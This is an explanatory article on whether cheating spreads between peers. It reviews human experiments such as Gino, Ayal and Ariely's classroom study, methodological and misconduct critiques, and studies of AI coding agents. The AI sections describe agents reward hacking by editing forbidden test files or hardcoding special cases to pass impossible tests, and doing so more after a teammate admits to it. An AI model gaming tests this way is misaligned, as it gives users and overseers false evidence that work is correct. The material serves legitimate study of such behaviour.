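# Does Cheating Spread Between Peers? Evidence from People and AI Agents

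## How cheating and peer influence are measured

Psychologists, economists and criminologists have long asked whether seeing a peer cheat makes a person more likely to cheat. Cheating here means breaking a stated rule to get a reward or a pass that one has not earned. The same question now arises for AI agents, which are language models that use tools for tasks such as reading files and running code, and which increasingly work in teams.

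*Contagion and Differentiation in Unethical Behavior* (Gino, Ayal and Ariely, 2009) describes a classroom experiment in which students had five minutes to solve twenty number puzzles, at fifty cents each. Nobody could solve all twenty in that time. After about a minute, a hired actor posing as a classmate stood up, said loudly that he had solved everything, and left with the full ten dollars. When time ran out, the other students reported their own scores, which nobody checked.

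In the version for AI agents, an agent must write a small program that passes five automatic tests, one of which is wrong. In the team chat, a teammate admits to faking the pass on a broken test of its own and adds that everyone does it. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) gave agents such a message in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*

The classmate and the teammate are both confederates, meaning people or scripted agents who pose as participants and follow the experimenter's instructions. If meeting a confederate causes the student or the agent to cheat more, the increase is called contagion. The term covers only increases caused by exposure, so it does not apply when cheaters simply seek out each other's company.

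### Measuring cheating in people

To study cheating, an experimenter has to let participants cheat without being caught and still be able to measure how much they cheat. The classroom scene uses the matrix task, in which participants search grids of twelve numbers for the two that add up to exactly 10 (3.81 and 6.19, say). In the version that Gino and colleagues used, participants count their own correct answers, write the total on a slip, shred the worksheet and pay themselves from an envelope of cash. Shredding the worksheet destroys the only evidence of their real score. In a comparison group, the experimenter marks the worksheets. Because assignment to the groups is random, both should solve about the same number of puzzles, and any gap between their average scores measures overclaiming.

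Some experimenters secretly code the worksheets so that they can match each claim to the true score. Even then, a false claim may be a mistake rather than a lie. *The Truth About Lies*, a meta-analysis of 565 experiments on dishonesty, points out that people miscount or believe they have found a pair when they have not.

The amount of cheating the task produces also varies a lot. Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018), in *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, ran one version in 25 laboratories. Participants tore out and kept their worksheets, and the researchers would pay only two people, drawn at random. The main analysis covered 19 of the laboratories. Among participants who first listed books from school, those who were free to cheat claimed an average of 0.15 more solved puzzles than those who were not. Among participants who first listed the Ten Commandments,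 the gap was 0.24. Average scores were a little above three, so this is very little cheating, and the smaller gap is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A peer could still raise cheating from this level but would have almost no room to lower it.

*Lies in Disguise* (Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi, 2008) introduced the other standard method, a private die roll. Participants rolled a die alone and reported the first number that came up. A report of 1 to 5 paid that many Swiss francs, and a 6 paid nothing. The experimenters stayed out of the room and invited participants to roll again as often as they liked to check that the die was fair, so the number left showing could not reveal whether someone had lied.

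Researchers can't prove that any single report is false, but they can detect cheating by comparing all the reports with what a fair die would produce. A fair die lands on each number one time in six, so about 65 of the 389 first-time participants should have rolled a 5, but 136 (35.0%) reported one. Only 25 (6.4%) reported the roll that paid nothing. The average claim was about 3.52 francs, compared with the 2.50 expected from honest reports.

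The same counts allow a rough estimate of how many people lied. If nobody lies to lose money, all 25 people who reported the worthless roll were honest. Honest people roll every number equally often, so there should be about 6 × 25 = 150 of them, or 39% of participants. The number who would claim the maximum whatever they rolled can be estimated from the surplus of 71 reports of a 5. One in six of these people really did roll a 5, so the surplus includes only the other five-sixths, and the whole group is about 71 × 6/5 = 85 people, or 22%. Both figures are upper limits. Many others lied without claiming the maximum, as 27.2% reported a 4, which is also well above one in six. The broad pattern held when Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi tripled the stakes, and when they had people return the unearned coins anonymously in sealed envelopes.

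This design makes peer influence harder to study, because someone who hears a classmate report a 5 cannot tell whether the classmate lied or was lucky. The actor in the 2009 experiment presumably finished implausibly early so that the others in the room would be sure they were seeing someone cheat. The choice of task may also change how large any effect is. Gerlach and colleagues found that a similar share of people lie in both tasks, but that liars exaggerate considerably more in die-roll experiments.

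A study of peer influence also has to compare people who met a cheat with other people, at the same stage, who met none. Measuring the same people before and after is not enough, because their reports can change anyway. When 111 people took part in the die-roll study twice, the share who reported a 5 rose from 31.5% to 52.3%, even though the study had no confederate. A before-and-after comparison would have counted that whole rise as peer influence.

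### Separating influence from selection

Evidence from outside the laboratory is usually correlational. For example, *Academic dishonesty and its relations to peer cheating and culture* (Zhao, Mao and colleagues, 2022) pooled studies of how students' own cheating correlates with the cheating they perceive among their peers. Part of such a correlation may reflect students' perceptions rather than their peers' behavior, because a student who cheats has a motive to believe that everyone does.

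Even if the friends' cheating is real and well measured, the correlation does not show influence, because people choose their friends. Someone who thinks little of exam rules may get on well with others who think the same, and all of them would have cheated anyway. Researchers call this homophily, or selection. Friends also share circumstances. Two friends may take the same course under the same inattentive invigilator, and both cheat because it is easy. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) describes a case in which a recent injury leads two students to become friends and also changes the weight of both. An observer who did not know about the injury would conclude that one friend's weight had affected the other's.

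Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, showed that observational data alone, however much is collected, generally cannot separate selection, contagion and the effect of people's own traits. Analysts can separate them only by making strong assumptions, either about the form that influence takes or about having measured every trait that matters.

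Researchers report the size of a peer effect in percentage points or as an odds ratio. Suppose 50 of 100 people cheat when left alone, and 60 of 100 cheat after seeing a peer do it. The rise is 10 percentage points. The odds of cheating are the number of people who cheat divided by the number who don't, so they rise from 50/50, or 1, to 60/40, or 1.5. The odds ratio is therefore 1.5. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The two measures can give quite different impressions of the same effect. A rise from 1% to 2% is only one percentage point, but its odds ratio is about 2.

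*Selection and Influence* (Gallupe, McLevey and Brown, 2019) pooled studies that tried to estimate both peer influence and the choice of similar friends. The studies covered offending in general, a wider category than cheating. Their averages convert to odds ratios of about 3.4 for influence and about 1.4 for friend choice, so both seem to matter, with influence having the larger effect. But Shalizi and Thomas's objection applies to these estimates, because any trait the original researchers didn't measure could have inflated the figure for influence.

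Random assignment avoids this problem. If a coin toss decides who meets the cheat, the people who do and the people who do not will be alike on average in character, friends and circumstances, including in ways nobody measured. Any difference between the groups beyond what chance would produce then comes from the meeting. The choice of comparison group also matters. Ozer and colleagues compared a confessing teammate with a silent one, because a team with no such member would have differed in membership as well as in what the agents heard.

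Researchers can also observe selection in the laboratory by letting participants choose their peers. In *Homophily, Peer Effects, and Dishonesty*, participants could misreport their performance for money, first alone and then with peers. Only those who had already cheated alone preferred peers similar to themselves. A given peer had about as large an effect when chosen by participants as when assigned at random. These results suggest that selection helps explain who ends up with whom, and that peers also influence behavior once they are together.

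### Measuring cheating in AI agents

AI agents usually cheat by reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. This leaves a record, but it can be hard to spot on an ordinary coding task because a pass looks the same in the results whether or not the agent cheated. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) therefore alters the tests of existing coding problems so that at least one test contradicts the written instructions. A program that follows the instructions can't pass every test, so the pass rate is the cheating rate, and the ideal score is zero.

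Ozer and colleagues' tasks follow the same logic. In one, the agent must write a short function that identifies leap years. In the Gregorian calendar, every year divisible by 4 is a leap year except century years not divisible by 400, so 1900 was not one. Four of the five tests follow this rule, but the fifth passes only if the function classifies 1900 as a leap year, so a correct function fails it. To pass all five, the agent has to edit the test file, which its instructions forbid, or write in a special exception for 1900 (hardcoding). Afterwards the software restores the original tests and runs them again. Unlike the die roll, this method identifies each individual cheat, and nobody has to judge whether the agent cheated.

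How often a model cheats depends heavily on the task and the wording of its instructions. Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, cheated on 76% of impossible tasks drawn from large software projects and on 2.9% of those drawn from short programming puzzles. On another set of puzzles, it cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% under strict ones, which told it to stop and explain if a test was flawed. A peer effect measured under one set of instructions may therefore differ greatly under another.

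The wording of the instructions also affects whether it is fair to call an agent's behavior "cheating." Ozer and colleagues told their agents to follow the specification, but also that the task would be accepted once all tests passed. This is close to the loosest wording that Zhong and colleagues tried. Some agents that hardcoded the answer may have been choosing between two conflicting instructions, which is less serious than breaking a clear rule. The comparison between peers is still valid because every agent had the same instructions, but the overall level of cheating may include some of these less serious cases.

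An average across models can understate how much a peer influences the models whose behaviour could change. Some models cheat on nearly every impossible task and some never do, so a peer can have little or no effect on them. This is why Ozer and colleagues could report a rise of only 3.3 percentage points together with an odds ratio of 1.96. Their odds ratio compares each model with itself, so it reflects the models whose behaviour could change.

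Cheating often involves deception, but the two are different. Deception means leading someone to believe something you think is false. A person who claims to have solved more puzzles than they did on the matrix task does both, because the false report is how they cheat. But in the self-timed version that Verschuere and colleagues ran, a participant could also cheat without deceiving anyone, by taking more than the permitted four minutes, solving more puzzles and reporting the number truthfully. The distinction is clearer with agents. In the experiment by Ozer and colleagues, one agent cheated and disclosed it, telling its user in the final report that it had "added a hardcoded special case". An agent could also do its task by the rules and then lie about something else. A finding that cheating spreads is therefore not evidence that lying spreads.

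Besides using peers, researchers can expose a model to bad behaviour by placing examples of it in the text the model reads before it acts. These are called in-context examples, and giving the model a few of them is called few-shot prompting. A teammate's message also reaches the model as text, but it comes from a member of the team, while an in-context example may have no sender.

### What a peer's cheating might change

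On one view, a peer's cheating changes what others see as the norm. Psychologists distinguish the descriptive norm, which is what most people in a situation are believed to do, from the injunctive norm, which is what most people are believed to approve of. The two can conflict, as when most of a class copies its homework and most of the class thinks copying is wrong. Seeing a classmate cheat might change a student's belief about what most of the class does. If so, the effect should depend on whether the classmate belongs to the student's in-group, the people the student counts as "us", because only their behavior reveals something about the student's own norms. Cheating by someone from the out-group may even make the student want to behave differently.

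A competing view is that the peer supplies information. The classmate who walks out with ten dollars shows that cheating goes unpunished, and the teammate who admits to hardcoding describes a method that works. Someone who wants only the money and is weighing the risk can learn this from a stranger or a rival as easily as from a friend. If this view is right, group membership should make little difference, and seeing a peer get caught should reduce cheating.

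Another view is that the original evidence is too weak to support any of the explanations. Research on dishonesty has faced allegations of data fraud and a series of retractions. Separately, Gerlach and colleagues found substantial signs of publication bias, the tendency for striking results to be published while null results are not, in almost all the measures of dishonesty they examined.

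## The case that a cheating peer changes the group's norm

One student who cheats is weak evidence of what a whole class does. Anyone who thinks a cheating peer changes the norm has to explain why one person's behavior has such a large effect, and why the effect depends on that person's group. Research on littering bears on the first question, and research on group identity bears on the second.

### How one person's behavior brings a norm into play

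Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, argued that studies of norms had given mixed results because researchers had not distinguished between two kinds of norm. People follow descriptive norms because something that everyone does is probably sensible, and injunctive norms because they expect others to approve or disapprove. When the two conflict, people follow whichever norm they are paying attention to, and a norm that nobody is thinking about has little effect.

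Their first test was in a hospital parking garage. The researchers either cleaned the floor or covered it with handbills, candy wrappers, cigarette butts and paper cups. As each of 139 visitors walked back to a car, someone working with the researchers came the other way and either dropped a large handbill or walked past empty-handed. The visitor then found a similar handbill under the windshield wiper. The garage had no trash cans, so the visitor could only take the handbill into the car or drop it.

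In the dirty garage, 32% of visitors littered when the confederate just walked by, and 54% did when the confederate littered. In the clean garage, the figures were 14% and 6%. Cialdini and colleagues argue that the falling handbill drew people's eyes to the floor, where they could see what most visitors had done. Copying alone should have raised littering in both garages. The drop in the clean garage is the more surprising change, but the evidence for it is thin. About seven of 50 people littered there when the confederate walked by, and two of 31 did when the confederate littered. Neither garage's change was statistically significant alone, although the combined pattern was.

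Two further experiments looked for the same drop in littering when people saw litter but nobody littering. At an amusement park, 18% of visitors dropped a handbill on a clean path, 10% did so when one handbill already lay there, and about 40% did so on the most littered paths. The decrease from 18% to 10% was again not significant. In a dormitory experiment with 484 residents, 10.7% littered a clean mailroom and 3.6% littered one that was clean except for a conspicuous piece of watermelon rind, a significant difference.

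Cialdini and colleagues then returned to the garage to study disapproval. They littered the floor heavily and, for some visitors, swept the litter into piles to suggest that somebody disapproved of it. When the litter was scattered, 45% of visitors who saw a confederate drop a handbill littered, compared with 33% of those who didn't. When it was in piles, the figures were 18% and 29%. As in the first experiment, the difference between the two changes was significant, but neither change was significant on its own.

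The researchers could not check what visitors were attending to, and they acknowledged that people may instead have disliked anyone who would litter a clean place and avoided littering to distance themselves from him. Their last experiment therefore used no litterer. They left handbills on the cars of 259 library visitors. Among visitors whose handbill asked them not to litter, 10% dropped it, compared with 25% of those whose handbill promoted the local art museum.

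Later research supports parts of this theory better than others. Kallgren, Reno and Cialdini (2000), in a second paper titled *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, reported three experiments with 552 adults, who followed the norm against littering only when something had focused them on it. In *The Transsituational Influence of Social Norms*, reminders of what people approve of reduced littering in both clean and dirty places, while reminders of what people do had a much less general effect. The finding about a single piece of litter has less support. According to *A focus theory of normative conduct*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, Bergquist and colleagues (2021) again found less littering in clean places, but their results for a single piece of litter contradicted the original. Cialdini and Jacobson (2021) replied that those results fit poorly with much other research on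 norms.

This theory's prediction for a classroom is unclear. A room where nobody has visibly cheated resembles the clean garage, where people littered less after seeing one person litter, so a lone cheat might make the others more honest. Gino and colleagues did not address this problem, because they described the garage result backwards, saying that the confederate's littering increased littering in the clean setting.

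A garage floor, though, shows what many earlier visitors did, and the confederate drew attention to that evidence. Students bent over their worksheets cannot see whether anyone else plans to overclaim, so the actor's behavior may be the only evidence they have. This answer is plausible, but it extends the theory to a situation that the littering experiments did not test.

### Why it should matter who cheats

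Tajfel and Turner (1979), in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, based their account on experiments that divided people into two groups, supposedly on the basis of a trivial task and in one study openly at random. The groups had no history and no conflict of interest. Each person then divided money between pairs of other participants, knowing only their code numbers and groups. People still tended to favor their own group, although many also cared about fairness. They would even accept less money for their own group if this put it further ahead of the other one.

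Tajfel and Turner explained this with social identity theory, which holds that part of a person's self-image comes from the groups they belong to. People want that part to be favorable, and they judge their group by comparing it with others, so they look for ways in which it is better. A student who sees someone from a rival university cheat can make a favorable comparison just by staying honest. If the cheater is from the student's own university, that comparison isn't available, and the cheating counts as evidence of how their own group behaves.

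Gino and colleagues combined the two theories. They proposed that an in-group member who cheats sets a standard for the descriptive norm, so others cheat more. Seeing an out-group member cheat instead reminds people that cheating is wrong and makes them want to distance themselves from the cheater, so they cheat less. To support the role of identification, they cited a survey of Australian citizens (Wenzel, 2004), in which social norms correlated with paying tax properly only among people who identified with the group that held them.

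Social identity theory also has conditions. Tajfel and Turner expected a group to set itself apart from another only if its members identify with their group, the situation lets them compare the groups on something they value, and the other group is a relevant rival, which is more likely when it is similar and close by. The University of Pittsburgh fits the last condition well because it is a neighbor and rival of Carnegie Mellon. It is less clear whether Carnegie Mellon students compare the two universities on honesty. The experiments behind the theory mostly concerned dividing rewards and rating performance, and none involved cheating.

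### Three explanations and what each predicts

Gino and colleagues compare this account with two others. One comes from the economics of crime, in which a person weighs the gain from an offense against the likely punishment. On this view, a student who sees someone cheat and get away with it will conclude that the risk is lower than it seemed, and so cheat more.

The other concerns attention to honesty, which Gino and colleagues called saliency. People can often cheat a little and still think well of themselves if they don't think too much about what they are doing. On this account, seeing someone cheat conspicuously should reduce cheating, because it makes people think about honesty and their own standards. Gino and colleagues based this account partly on an earlier experiment in which people who had tried to recall the Ten Commandments did not cheat at all, a result that Verschuere and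 colleagues later failed to reproduce.

They designed four conditions for which these explanations predict different results. In the control condition the experimenter marked the worksheets, and in the shredder condition students marked and shredded their own. The other two conditions added an actor who cheated, dressed as a fellow student in one and as a student of the rival university in the other.

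| Explanation | Predicted average claims, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Chance of being caught | Control, then shredder, then both actor conditions about equally |
| Attention to honesty | Control, then both actor conditions about equally, then shredder |
| Social norms | Control, then rival actor, then shredder, then fellow-student actor |

Only the social-norms account predicts more cheating in one actor condition than in the shredder condition, and less in the other. This is the riskiest of the three predictions, and a matching result would be hard to explain by the chance of being caught or by attention alone.

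The comparison also assumes that students respond to the cheating itself, not just to hearing a high score. Another experiment, described by Ariely (2012) in *Women, Men, and Math Problems*, provides some evidence for this. Students claimed an average of six correct answers whether they thought their peers had solved an average of four puzzles or eight. An unremarkable difference in other people's scores apparently did not lead them to cheat more. But neither average was close to a claim of having solved all twenty.

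### The actor in the classroom

The participants were 141 Carnegie Mellon students, with an average age of 22, in twelve sessions of 8 to 14 people. Gino and colleagues randomly assigned whole sessions to conditions, because everyone in a room would see the same actor. Each condition therefore had only three sessions on average.

Each student started with ten dollars in one envelope and put any money they had not earned into a second envelope, which went into a box. In the shredder condition, the experimenter stayed at her desk and did not check anything.

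When the actor announced, about a minute in, that he had solved everything, the experimenter reminded him of the procedure. After using the shredder, he said that his envelope for unearned money was empty. She replied that if he had nothing to return, he was free to go. He thanked her and left smiling. So the students saw the person in charge leave an impossible claim unchallenged. The two actor conditions differed only in the actor's T-shirt, which was plain in one and a University of Pittsburgh shirt in the other.

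The average claims followed the order that the social-norms account predicted. Gino and colleagues showed the averages only in a chart, but Ariely later gave rounded figures of 7 puzzles in the control condition, 15 with the fellow-student actor and 9 with the rival. *The Honest Truth 4*, a blog post by The 7 Circles summarizing Ariely's 2012 book, implies an average of 12 for the shredder condition. If the control group's average reflects what students could really solve, students overclaimed by about five puzzles when they saw no one cheat, eight after seeing a fellow student cheat, and two after seeing a rival cheat. Each actor condition differed significantly from the shredder condition. The rival's group also claimed significantly more than the control group, so students who saw the rival cheated less than those in the shredder condition but still cheated.

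Some students claimed to have solved all 20 puzzles, as the actor had, but only after the five minutes were up. Nine of the 37 students who saw the fellow-student actor did this (24.3%), compared with one of the 28 who saw the rival (3.6%). The odds ratio is about 8.7, but a second claim in the rival's group would have cut it to about 4.2. Gino and colleagues gave no matching figure for the shredder condition, so it is unclear how much the fellow student encouraged maximum claims and how much the rival discouraged them.

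These copies do not seem to account for the whole rise. If 37 students averaged 15 and nine of them claimed 20, the other 28 must have averaged about 13, still slightly above the average of 12 claimed by students who saw no cheat. The actor may have made some overclaiming more acceptable to students who would not go as far as he did, but students may also have believed that nobody was checking.

### A question in place of a cheat

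In the first experiment, the actor's cheating could have affected both the norm and the students' attention to honesty. Gino and colleagues ran a second experiment to look at attention separately. They recruited 92 students from introductory business courses, who took part for course credit plus whatever they claimed on the puzzles. The experiment had six sessions and three conditions. The control and shredder conditions were the same as before. In the third condition, the actor interrupted the instructions to ask whether cheating was OK, and the experimenter told him he could do as he liked. After that, he behaved like everyone else and did not leave early.

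Students who heard this exchange claimed less than those in the shredder condition and more than those in the control condition, and all the differences were significant. The 7 Circles gives their average as ten puzzles.

Gino and colleagues attributed the fall in cheating to attention for two reasons. The students had not seen the actor cheat, so they had no new example of what people in the group did. The experimenter's reply also suggested that cheating carried no penalty, so a student who was weighing the risk should have cheated more. The actor's question made everyone think about cheating, and they concluded that this made students apply their own standards more strictly.

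The second reason is fairly convincing, but the first is less so. The actor showed no behavior, so he could hardly have changed the descriptive norm, but he may still have affected the injunctive one. People do not usually ask whether something is OK unless they suspect that it isn't, and the question could have reminded everyone that others disapprove of cheating. In Cialdini's theory, norms affect behavior when people are paying attention to them, so attention and norms are not really rival explanations. The library handbills that asked people not to litter worked in much the same way. The students may have cheated less because they were thinking about their own standards, other people's disapproval, or both, and the experiment cannot separate these.

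The question may also have made some students suspect that the study was about cheating. They might then have claimed less to look good, even though the experimenter said she did not mind.

### What follows if the data are sound

Critics have raised doubts about both the data and the statistics. Taken at face value, the results best support the conclusion that the T-shirt mattered. Students in both actor conditions saw the same man make the same claim and leave with the same money, yet the students' own claims differed by about six puzzles between the two conditions. A lower perceived risk of being caught cannot explain this difference unless the students thought the risk depended on the cheat's university. They might have thought so, since a fellow student's escape is better evidence of how Carnegie Mellon treats its own students. But this would only explain why seeing the rival cheat raised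 cheating less than seeing the fellow student did, and seeing the rival actually lowered it.

The experiment by Gino and colleagues measures the gap between the two actors, but it cannot show how much of the rise after the fellow student cheated was due to a changed norm. It therefore does not support their further conclusion that weighing costs and benefits could not be a main cause of dishonesty in their setting. Two explanations fit the averages exactly. In the first, seeing anyone get away with cheating adds three puzzles to the average claim, so information about risk accounts for the whole effect of the fellow student, and the rival's T-shirt takes six puzzles off. In the second, that information adds nothing, the fellow student's identity adds three puzzles, and the rival's removes three.

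The drop in claims after the rival cheated also has more than one possible explanation. The actor's question alone seems to have lowered claims by about two puzzles, compared with three for the rival's cheating, though the comparison is rough because the figures come from different groups of students. Still, the rival might have lowered claims mostly by drawing attention to honesty, and students' wish to distance themselves from him might have added little. If so, the fellow student's cheating must also have drawn attention to honesty, and his influence on the norm would have had to outweigh that effect. Gino and colleagues similarly speculated that an in-group cheat might have an even larger effect if the cheating were less conspicuous.

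The plain T-shirt is a weak sign of shared membership because it did not identify the actor with any group. Ariely (2009), in *3 irrational lessons from the Bernie Madoff scandal*, wrote that it "made him part of the student group", which is a natural assumption in a Carnegie Mellon classroom. Two months earlier, however, Ariely had told Kai Ryssdal (2009), in *When people cheat on Wall Street*, that the actor wore a Carnegie Mellon sweatshirt.

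Gino and colleagues cited an earlier study that used clothing to mark group membership, but the plain shirt had a different role in that study. Levine, Prosser and colleagues (2005), in *Identity and Emergency Intervention*, had a jogger fall and clutch his ankle in front of Manchester United fans at an English university. Among the fans who noticed, 12 of 13 helped when he wore a Manchester United shirt, 3 of 10 when he wore the shirt of Liverpool, the team's great rival, and 4 of 12 when his shirt was plain. Levine and colleagues used the plain shirt to give no information about the jogger's group, and fans helped him about as often in it as in the Liverpool shirt.

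In a second experiment, they first got Manchester United fans to think of themselves as football fans in general. This time 7 of 10 helped the man in the Liverpool shirt, compared with 8 of 10 for the man in a United shirt and 2 of 9 for the man in the plain shirt. So people can see someone in the same shirt as an outsider or as one of "us", depending on which group they have in mind. The Carnegie Mellon students could have seen the man in the Pittsburgh shirt as a rival or as another student, and Gino and colleagues did not report checking which.

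The experiment also had no actor who behaved honestly. Cialdini and colleagues had a confederate walk past even the garage visitors who saw no littering, but the students in the shredder condition met no actor at all. Besides seeing no cheating, these students had no interruption, saw nobody leave early and met no visitor from a rival university. A Pittsburgh shirt might have made students think about their own university's reputation and claim less, even if its wearer had solved seven puzzles and paid himself for seven. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed to compare an honest and a cheating actor in each shirt.

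Gino and colleagues also did not report measuring the norm itself. On the social-norms account, the fellow student changed what the others believed about how people in their group behave, and this belief changed what they claimed. The researchers asked students to write their age and gender on the slip with their scores, but do not mention asking how many classmates the students thought were cheating or whether those classmates would approve.

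## The case that the original studies cannot be relied on

Skeptics can argue that there is no longer a good reason to trust the 2009 results, even without proof that anyone made them up. Nobody outside the team can check the data, and journals have since retracted papers by two of the three authors, Francesca Gino and Dan Ariely, over signs of data tampering. The main experiment had about three sessions per condition, and its analysis seems to have treated students in the same room as independent. When 25 laboratories repeated a famous experiment from the same line of research, they did not find the original effect. Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of either 2009 experiment, although the procedure needs little more than worksheets, a shredder and an actor. On this view, it is sensible to set the paper aside and look elsewhere for evidence of peer influence.

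Some of these points concern the 2009 paper itself. Others concern only its authors' other work, which is weaker evidence about this paper.

### What is known about the 2009 paper

Many Co-Authors is a website where Gino's collaborators report where the data in their joint papers came from. Its entry for the 2009 paper, *Paper #135*, has answers from her co-authors Ariely and Shahar Ayal, but none from Gino. According to the entry, neither co-author ever had the raw data for either experiment, and no data are available for reproducing the results. Ayal said that Gino helped collect the data for both experiments, while Ariely said he did not know whether she had.

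Two of the three authors can describe what the team set out to do, but they cannot confirm the numbers from their own records. Those numbers include the rounded averages that Ariely later gave in public, which he must have taken from someone's summary of the results. Psychologists rarely posted their data in 2009, so missing data are not in themselves a sign of misconduct. But without the data, nobody can now check the analysis or run a better one.

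No university or journal has announced a finding of fabrication in the 2009 paper by Gino and colleagues. As of March 2026, its PubMed record showed no retraction, correction or expression of concern (a journal's notice that it has doubts about a paper it has not retracted). No one appears to have repeated the original procedure with new participants (a direct replication), which is the most obvious test of whether the finding is real.

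### Misconduct cases involving two of the authors

Harvard Business School, where Gino was a professor, received allegations of research misconduct against her in 2021. In 2023, Data Colada, a blog by Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joe Simmons, published evidence of fraud in four papers she co-authored. Journals have retracted all four. Harvard put Gino on leave that year and revoked her tenure in May 2025. Carapezza (2025), in *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties*, reported that an internal investigation had found falsified data in her research on why people lie and cheat.

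Gino denies misconduct and sued Harvard. On November 2, 2026, a federal judge ruled for Harvard on all eight of her claims without a trial. The judge found that Harvard had substantial evidence for its sanctions but emphasized that he was not deciding whether Gino had committed misconduct (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims, Averting Trial*).

Gino has asked the court to reconsider its ruling on her breach-of-contract claim, as Chavez and Devine Guzmán (2026) reported in *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*. She argues that Harvard's finding on one of the papers relied on a timeline of computer files that Harvard's own forensic expert disagreed with. The court has not yet ruled on Harvard's counterclaim for defamation, which alleges that she gave the university a falsified dataset to rebut the misconduct allegations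 against her.

The four retracted papers came out in 2012, 2014, 2015 and 2020. A fifth case, a 2011 paper on leadership, is closer to the 2009 paper in both date and method. In its experiment, small teams folded T-shirts alongside confederates who behaved either actively or passively. In a November 2026 post, the bloggers compared an early data file kept by a research assistant with a later file, created under Gino's name, that contained the published data (Joe, Leif and Uri, *Data Falsificada #5*). The number of shirts differed between the files for 29 of 159 participants, and the bloggers present the changes as evidence of fraud. They also believe that many more of Gino's papers contain fabricated data, but that belief is not evidence about any particular experiment.

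Ariely and Gino co-authored the retracted 2012 paper, which reported that people are more honest when they sign a form at the top instead of the bottom. Ariely supervised one of its experiments, which used data from the insurance company The Hartford. The company told NPR that someone had altered the data after it gave them to Ariely and before the paper appeared (*Did two honesty researchers fabricate their data?*). Ariely denies that he was responsible. Data Colada concluded that a different person had tampered with the data for another experiment in the same paper.

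Duke University, where Ariely works, investigated him for almost three years. According to *About the investigation of my work* (Ariely, 2024), a statement that Duke approved for posting, the committee found no evidence that he falsified data or knowingly used falsified data, but concluded that he should have done more to keep faulty data out of the 2012 paper. *Data Colada Accuses Duke's Dan Ariely Of Tampering With Data* (Ethier, 2026) reports that Duke has repeatedly declined to confirm or describe these findings.

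In a further case, *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2026) analyzed files from a 2002 paper on procrastination by Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch. In one condition, 18 of the 20 participants matched another participant exactly in the number of corrections they made on each of three proofreading tasks. The bloggers concluded that someone had tampered with the data or made them up. *Psychological Science*, which also published the 2009 paper, retracted the 2002 paper on September 2, 2026. In Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted*, Ariely says that the data "cannot be trusted" and that he is not sure how this happened. As of early September, Duke had not said whether it would open a new investigation.

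None of this shows that anything is wrong with the 2009 data, and Ayal was not an author of any of these papers. But readers who cannot check an experiment usually rely on the people who ran it, and these cases make that harder. They also show that investigators tend to discover tampering by examining data files. In two of the cases, the files the bloggers used survived only because someone else had kept them: a research assistant for the leadership study and, for the procrastination study, an economist who had asked for the data in 2006. Nobody has produced such a file for the 2009 experiments, so the lack of any finding against the paper is only weak evidence that its data are sound.

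### How much twelve sessions can show

Even if all the data are genuine, the statistical analysis has a problem. Gino and colleagues assigned whole sessions to conditions, but they seem to have tested the results as if they had assigned each student separately.

A dozen students in one room provide less information than a dozen students in separate rooms, because the same events affect all of their claims. The actor may be more convincing on some days than on others, or somebody may laugh as he leaves, and either could shift every claim in that session in the same direction. If cheating is contagious, the students should also influence one another, so the hypothesis itself predicts that claims from the same session will be similar.

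The researchers appear to have tested the differences between conditions against the differences between individual students in the same session, rather than the differences between sessions. An F statistic compares the variation between conditions with the variation left over within them. The second number in its parentheses is the degrees of freedom for that leftover variation, roughly the number of independent observations used to estimate it. The result for the four conditions in the first experiment was F(3, 129) = 26.01, and 129 equals 141 students minus 12 sessions. The second experiment's result was F(2, 86) = 8.47, and 86 equals 92 students minus 6 sessions. A test against the differences between sessions would have had only 8 degrees of freedom in the first experiment (12 sessions minus 4 conditions) and 3 in the second (6 minus 3).

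A standard correction gives an idea of how much this matters. It divides the test statistic by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of people in a session. The Greek letter ρ (rho) stands for the share of the variation within a condition that comes from differences between sessions. If sessions in the same condition do not differ at all beyond chance, ρ is 0 and the correction changes nothing. With 12 people per session and a ρ of 0.05, the correction is 1 + 11 × 0.05 = 1.55. With a ρ of 0.10 it is 2.10. Nobody can calculate the true ρ without the data, so these values are only illustrations.

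The easiest result to correct is the difference in how many students copied the actor's claim to have solved all 20 puzzles (nine of 37 against one of 28). Gino and colleagues reported a chi-square statistic of 5.27, above the 3.84 needed for significance at the usual 5% level.

| ρ | Correction | Number of independent students that the 141 are worth | Corrected chi-square | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
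| 0 | 1.00 | 141 | 5.27 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | 1.55 | 91 | 3.40 | 0.065 |
| 0.10 | 2.10 | 67 | 2.51 | 0.11 |

The result stops being significant once ρ exceeds about 0.034, so even slight similarity within sessions would be enough to undo it.

The differences in average claims hold up better, though some more than others. Dividing the overall F of 26.01 by 2.10 leaves about 12.4, well above the 4.07 required with 8 degrees of freedom, so it is very unlikely that all four conditions were really the same. But part of that result comes from the control condition, where nobody could cheat. The case for peer influence depends on how the two actor conditions compare with the shredder condition and with each other.

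Gino and colleagues reported only p-value thresholds for these comparisons, which allow a rough check. The drop after the rival cheated had a p-value below 0.01 and presumably not below 0.001, since they used the stricter threshold elsewhere. The drop was therefore between about 2.6 and 3.4 standard errors. For averages, the correction multiplies each standard error by the square root of 1.55 if ρ is 0.05, or of 2.10 if ρ is 0.10. This reduces the drop to between 2.1 and 2.7 standard errors in the first case and between 1.8 and 2.3 in the second. With 8 degrees of freedom, it must reach 2.3 to be statistically significant, so it is borderline if ρ is 0.05 and probably falls short if ρ is 0.10.

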